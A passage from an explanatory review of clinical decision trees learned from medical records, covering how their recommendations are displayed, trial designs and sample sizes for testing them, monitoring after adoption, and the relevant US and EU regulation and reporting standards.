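A surgeon can see at once that the recommendation depends on very few deaths and that both intervals include zero benefit. The Hartford interval doesn't account for the search that produced the tree, so the leaf should most prominently show an honest estimate, adjusted for differences between the arms. The St. Vincent's row is only a rough substitute, because its figures are unadjusted and depend on imputed CT measurements.

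The leaf should also list factors that probably influenced past treatment choices but are missing from the records. In heart valve decisions, one such factor might be how frail the patient looked to the surgeon. A doctor who knows this factor is missing can consider whether it applies to their patient.

The wording of a recommendation matters too. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with an AI system more often when it gave instructions than when it presented information neutrally. The balloon tree's leaves give instructions, such as "Prescribe REBOA". Showing the results of both treatments would give the reader evidence for and against the recommendation. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and made trust more appropriate, though the study had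 only ten participants.

This may be too much to read in an emergency. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed a prototype to four physicians and four intensive-care nurses. Its main screen gave the system's certainty and a warning about unusual input values, and a second screen gave more detail, including which values had been available. The physicians found the second screen useful, but the nurses found it too detailed. A policy tree could similarly show the counts and the honest estimate first, mark any imputed value for the current patient, and put the list of unrecorded factors on a second screen.

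Nobody has shown that such a display would help clinicians reject bad recommendations, and it might just increase their trust. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians a tree with some recommendations deliberately reversed, showing the extra information to only half of them, and counting how many correct and incorrect recommendations each group accepts.

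## What must be shown in new patients before clinical use?

No published study appears to have given doctors a policy tree learned from medical records and then measured how their patients did, though some trials may be registered but not yet reported. There is also no published report of a hospital using one in routine care. The external tests of the colorectal trees and of the heart-valve tree by Stoumpou and colleagues used only patients who had been treated before anyone consulted the tree.

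Prospective testing is also rare for other medical software. HealthDay (2026) describes a survey of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025. Only 2.5 percent had a link to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found 41 randomized trials of machine-learning tools across all of medicine.

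### The closest randomized tests

A few randomized trials have tested other kinds of individualized treatment rule. Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, studied mental health services in England, which start most patients on guided self-help or something similar and move them to longer psychotherapy if that fails. Their algorithm predicted each patient's chance of recovery and recommended immediate psychotherapy for those with poor prospects. The researchers randomly assigned 30 clinicians either to see the recommendations or to follow the usual guidelines, and 951 of their patients entered the study.

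Among patients with significant depression at the start, 52.3 percent recovered when their clinicians saw the algorithm's recommendation and 45.1 percent when they did not (odds ratio 1.40, 95 percent interval 1.04 to 1.87). Treatment matched the recommendation for 89.7 percent of the first group and 63.3 percent of the second, so the algorithm changed treatment for about 26 patients in 100. If the whole 7-point gain came from those patients, their recovery rate would have risen by about 27 points, which is implausibly large.

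Part of the gain may have other causes. Clinicians knew which group they were in when they recruited patients, and the algorithm rated 27 percent of patients as complex cases in one group and 18 percent in the other. Delgadillo and colleagues adjusted for initial depression scores, but not for every difference. They had expected the benefit to come from complex cases sent straight to psychotherapy. Recovery among complex cases was 39.4 percent with the algorithm and 33.8 percent without it, but the difference was not significant. The gain was clearer among the other patients.

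The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of PETRUSHKA, a tool that recommends an antidepressant using trial results, real-world data and the patient's own preferences about side effects. The trial randomly assigned 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom to the tool or to usual care. Within eight weeks, 17 percent of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their drug, compared with 27 percent of the usual-care group. Depression scores were also lower in the PETRUSHKA group at 24 weeks, but fewer than half of the participants provided scores at that point. Patients and doctors knew who had used the tool, and only the PETRUSHKA group had a structured discussion of side effects. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told ConsultantLive that testing whether this discussion produced the benefit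 would take a much larger sample and a different design.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a trial in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Half received insulin doses recommended by a machine-learning system, and half received doses chosen by senior specialists. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, blood sugar was in the target range 76.4 percent of the time with the system and 73.6 percent with the specialists. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +8.0 percentage points. This shows that the system was not much worse than the specialists over five days, on an outcome that doctors can see within hours.

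Random assignment protects only the comparison between the assigned groups. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* reports that, in a trial of a therapy-planning tool with 538 patients, patients did better by about 0.3 standard deviations when therapists followed the tool's recommendations. Therapists decided whether to follow them, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, just as past patients whose treatment matched a tree may differ from those whose treatment did not.

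### Freezing the tree and running it silently

Before testing a tree on new patients, researchers have to freeze it. They should freeze the splits, the program that fills in missing values, and the time at which staff take each measurement. The same patient can end up in different leaves depending on whether blood pressure is taken on arrival or an hour later. A written protocol should also state who is eligible, when a doctor may override the tree, the main outcome, and the rule for stopping early. *Beyond Recanalization*, a review of stroke treatment, recommends freezing a model, validating it at several other centers, and then running it in silent mode.

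In a silent run, the tree produces recommendations for real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees the results. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting without any effect on care. For a policy tree, a silent run can answer several practical questions:

- Inputs: how often is each measurement available when the doctor has to decide?
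- Overlap: in each leaf, how many patients receive the recommended treatment under current care?
- Disagreement: how often would the tree have changed the doctor's choice?
- Unrecorded reasons: what did the doctor know that the records omit?

Researchers can answer the last question by asking doctors to note the reason for each choice when they make it. In trauma care, they could add the ultrasound result and the time of the decision to use a balloon. The earlier estimates for the balloon tree were unreliable because these facts were missing.

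A silent run is less informative for a treatment tree than for a diagnostic program. When a program detects a fracture on an X-ray, a later scan shows whether it was right, but if a tree recommends surgery and the doctor prescribes a drug, no one learns how the patient would have done after surgery.

Agreement with experts is reassuring about an algorithm's safety, but it isn't evidence of better care. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, an expert panel chose reference insulin doses for 40 patients. The algorithm's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones, so it doses much as experienced doctors do.

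According to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, no formal guidance exists for silent trials in health care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project called CANAIRI that is writing some, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, ethics boards in the United States can usually review a silent trial quickly, but they must first determine whether the software is a medical device.

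### What the trial should compare

The basic design is to randomly assign patients to tree-guided treatment or usual care and compare the two groups' outcomes. Statisticians call this a strategy design because it tests a way of choosing treatments instead of a single treatment. It tests whether using the tree improves outcomes over usual care, which matters most to a hospital, but a good result does not prove that the tree's splits are useful.

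Suppose a drug cuts mortality from 10 to 6 percent in every kind of patient. Doctors usually give it to 30 percent of patients, and a tree with meaningless splits recommends it for 80 percent. Mortality will be 8.8 percent under usual care and 6.8 percent if doctors follow the tree. A trial comparing the two will show a real benefit of 2 percentage points, although giving everyone the drug would have cut mortality to 6 percent.

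Kunz, Jaki and Stallard (2018), in *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker‐strategy design*, analyze this problem for trials in which a laboratory test guides treatment. One of their solutions is to give the drug to randomly chosen patients in the comparison group, in the same proportion as the rule would treat. In the example, 80 percent of each group would then receive the drug, mortality would be 6.8 percent in both, and the trial would correctly show that the splits add nothing.

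A simpler solution for a policy tree is to add a third group in which everyone receives the best single treatment, which would be epinephrine for the septic-shock tree.

Researchers can also randomly assign patients to the competing treatments within each leaf. This tests each recommendation directly, and *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* notes that many statisticians consider such designs more efficient. But such a trial doesn't show what doctors do with the tree's advice.

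### Randomizing patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomizing individual patients is the most efficient design, but the same doctor may then treat patients in both groups. After seeing the tree's advice for some patients, the doctor may apply it to the others too, which makes the groups more alike. A short tree makes this worse, because doctors can memorize it.

Cluster designs avoid the problem by randomizing clinicians, clinics or hospitals rather than individual patients. Delgadillo and colleagues randomized clinicians for this reason. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* randomized clinics, because most of the clinicians worked at only one clinic.

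Patients in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. The required sample size grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With 400 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 5.

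In the depression trial, Delgadillo and colleagues found no significant clustering by clinician (p = 0.11) and left it out of their main model. With about 27 patients per clinician in that analysis, however, even a correlation of 0.02 between the outcomes of patients who shared a clinician would have raised the p-value for the main result from 0.03 to about 0.07.

### How many patients a trial needs

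Suppose 8 percent of patients die under usual care, and researchers predict that a tree would cut mortality by a fifth, to 6.4 percent. For two equal groups, the number of patients in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the trial's power). The answer is about 4,100 patients per group, or 8,200 in total.

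A trial could randomize only patients on whom the tree and the doctor disagree, because the others would get the same treatment in either group. If the tree and the doctors agree on half of all patients, the whole benefit comes from the other half, whose mortality must fall by 3.2 points for the overall rate to fall by 1.6. If their mortality under usual care is also 8 percent, it has to fall to 4.8 percent, and the trial needs about 900 patients per group to detect that. The researchers would have to screen about 3,700 patients to find them, which is still less than half of the 8,200 needed if every patient is randomized.

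The calculation assumes that outcomes are independent, that nobody drops out, and that doctors follow the tree for every patient assigned to it. Doctors must also record their choice before the software shows whether the tree recommends something different. Patients for whom the two differ may be sicker than average. If 12 percent of these patients die under usual care and following the tree still prevents 3.2 deaths per 100, the trial needs about 1,400 patients per group.

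A trial needs many more patients when doctors override the policy's recommendations. If doctors reject 30 percent of the recommendations that differ from their own choice, and the rejected ones are no better or worse than the rest, the measured benefit shrinks by 30 percent. The number of patients required is inversely proportional to the square of the benefit, so it roughly doubles.

| Scenario | Patients per group, everyone randomized | Patients per group, only disagreements randomized |
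|---|---|---|
| Predicted benefit is correct, doctors follow the tree | 4,100 | 900 |
| Doctors override 30 percent of changed recommendations | 8,600 | 2,000 |
| True benefit is half the prediction | 17,200 | 4,100 |

The last row matters most for trees learned from records, because the winner's curse and confounding often exaggerate the predicted benefit. If researchers size a trial for the full predicted benefit, with 4,100 patients per group, and the true benefit is half as large, the trial has only about a 28 percent chance of detecting it. They should size the trial to detect the smallest benefit that would justify using the tree.

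The main analysis should keep all patients in their assigned groups, because analyzing only those whose doctors followed the tree would bring back confounding by indication. Doctors' reasons for overriding the tree can show which information it lacks.

The MINDACT trial, which enrolled 6,693 patients with breast cancer, used the disagreement design. Its researchers estimated each patient's risk from clinical features and from MammaPrint, a test of 70 genes. According to *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions*, patients at low risk on both measures had no chemotherapy, those at high risk on both received it, and the trial randomized those whose two estimates disagreed. *Beyond Chemotherapies* reports that among patients with high clinical but low genetic risk, the rate of five-year survival without distant spread was 1.5 percentage points lower in those who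 skipped chemotherapy.

MINDACT mainly tested whether these patients did well enough without chemotherapy, defined as at least 92 percent surviving five years without distant spread. The rate was 94.7 percent. But *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* points out that the trial was too small to measure the benefit of chemotherapy precisely. By the formula above, detecting a 1.5-point difference would take about 3,000 patients per group, and this category had 1,550 in all. The trial still gave patients a useful figure to weigh against the risks of chemotherapy, which include severe heart failure and leukemia, each in about 0.5 percent of patients.

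### When an existing trial can replace a new one

To test a tree, a finished trial must have compared the right treatments, recorded the tree's inputs, and enrolled patients like those the tree is meant for. It must also have enough patients in the leaves where the tree recommends something other than the best single treatment. The trial used to test the colorectal trees had too few such patients.

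The researchers should fix the tree before they see the trial's outcomes, because different analyses of one trial can reach different conclusions. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* describes two reports that applied causal forests to the same two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment. One report found that the benefit varied between patients and the other did not. Buell, Self and colleagues (2024) followed a better process in their study of oxygen targets in intensive care. They built their model of individual treatment effects in one randomized trial and validated it in another.

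Comparing results from medical records with an existing trial can also be an inexpensive way to detect a bad rule. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, used hospital records to emulate DAPA-HF, a trial of the heart-failure drug dapagliflozin. In the trial, 11.6 percent of patients on the drug died, compared with 13.9 percent on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.83. In the records, only 149 of 9,014 patients had taken the drug, and the hazard ratio was 1.68, with an interval from 0.83 to 3.41.

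A one-split tree then divided the patients into a group that seemed to benefit (hazard ratio 0.20, with 47 treated patients) and one that seemed to be harmed (6.68, with 102). Li and colleagues regard these subgroups as clinically meaningful, but the trial's results are a strong reason to doubt this. The "harm" group contained 60 percent of the patients in the records. If the trial had a similar mix, then even if the drug had prevented every death in the other 40 percent, about 38 percent of patients on dapagliflozin would have died, over three times the actual rate.

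Li and colleagues propose using such subgroups to decide whom future trials enroll. If the entry criteria come from a biased tree, a trial may exclude the patients whose outcomes would have shown that the tree is wrong.

Researchers can use a past trial to estimate the effect of the recommended treatments, but not how doctors would respond to the tree. If many doctors would override it, a new trial is still necessary.

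### Emergencies

Patients who are bleeding to death can't discuss a trial, and doctors have little time to enroll them. US regulations allow emergency research without prior consent under strict conditions, including consultation with the local community. The British balloon trial randomized such patients, but it took four and a half years to enroll 90.

A trial needs fewer patients to detect a larger benefit. The spleen researchers predict that following their tree would cut mortality in severe shock from 36 to 18 percent. A trial would need only about 90 patients per group to detect that difference, even without excluding patients on whom the tree and surgeons agree. If the true benefit were 5 percentage points, the trial would need about 1,400 per group.

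Whole hospitals could also switch between the tree and usual care in randomly chosen months, so that no one has to randomize a dying patient. Staff would know which one was in use, so the criteria for including patients must leave them no discretion. Random assignment is hard to justify if doctors are convinced that one option is dangerous. For example, an ethics committee might reject a trial that withholds surgery from unstable patients with a torn spleen. Researchers could begin with patients whose treatment surgeons disagree about.

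### Monitoring after adoption

A tree that passes a trial can later become wrong because surgeons get better at a procedure, a new drug replaces an old one, or a hospital starts to receive sicker patients. New laboratory equipment can also change what a threshold means. Hospitals should track missing inputs, the share of patients in each leaf, overrides and deaths, and keep a record of every version of the tree.

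Death counts at a single hospital are a poor way to detect harm from the tree. A hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year and 8 percent mortality would average 80 deaths a year, but chance alone will usually produce between 63 and 97. If the tree raised mortality by a fifth, the average would be 96, still within that range. Hospitals can detect harm sooner by pooling their results.

Using the tree also changes the records collected afterward. Suppose a leaf contains 1,000 patients a year and doctors follow its recommendation for 980 of them. They choose the alternative for the other 20, for reasons the records may not include. Overlap is worse than before adoption, and confounding may be stronger. Researchers who refit the tree on these records will have little evidence that could reveal a mistake.

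An effective tree can also make an accurate model appear to overestimate risk. This would happen if the model predicted 8 percent mortality and the tree cut it to 6.4 percent. A program that updates the model automatically would then lower the predicted risk for these patients, without accounting for the treatment that reduced it. In the same way, an earlier model underestimated the risk for pneumonia patients with asthma because doctors had treated them intensively.

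One remedy is to keep randomizing a small share of patients in leaves where the evidence is still uncertain. If 10 percent of the 1,000 patients received a randomly chosen alternative, hospitals would have a fair comparison with 100 patients each year instead of a biased one with 20. Another is to introduce the tree at hospitals in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. Clinical AI Beyond Development found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire clinical models.

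### Regulation

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support recommendations to health professionals, and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, excludes software for urgent decisions because doctors lack the time to review its reasoning. The balloon and spleen trees would therefore probably count as devices, while a tree for choosing chemotherapy could qualify for the exemption. A doctor who can read a tree's splits still can't review the evidence behind them, so a readable tree may not meet the fourth condition as easily as it seems to. Developers of exempt software don't have to show the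 FDA that patients benefit. Even for regulated devices, the figures in the HealthDay report suggest that authorization rarely depends on a trial of patient outcomes.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for treatment decisions. Such software is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess it, and the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence and follow up after sale. Class III devices generally require a clinical investigation, but the regulation does not require a randomized comparison with usual care. Hospitals that build software for their own use face lighter rules under certain conditions.

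For medical AI that needs an independent assessment, the EU's AI Act adds requirements including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. They were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest. The requirements address how developers build and supervise a system, so a developer could meet them with a tree whose estimated benefit is due to an unrecorded factor.

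### Reporting standards

Reporting standards cover what researchers should disclose, not how good the results must be. Different standards apply at different stages of a policy tree's development. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* notes that DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluation, safety and human factors, and *TRIAGE* recommends SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI for trials.

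| Standard | Stage | What researchers should report about a tree | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET (2025) | Emulating a trial with records | Entry criteria, treatments, start of follow-up, assumptions about confounding | How the algorithm searched for the tree, and whether the evaluation was honest |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing and testing prediction models | Data sources, missing values, accuracy, fairness | Whether predictions hold for treatments that patients did not receive |
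| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First use with clinicians | Intended users, errors, safety, how clinicians respond to advice | Whether patients do better than under usual care |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI (2020) | Protocols and reports of randomized trials | Software version, handling of inputs, use of the output, analysis of errors | Whether to compare the tree with the best single treatment |

No standard in the table requires researchers to report how many patients in each leaf received the recommended treatment, or to compare the tree's honest value with that of the best single treatment. Researchers can do both without waiting for a new checklist. Plana and colleagues also found that most of the 41 trials they reviewed did not fully follow the existing reporting guidelines.
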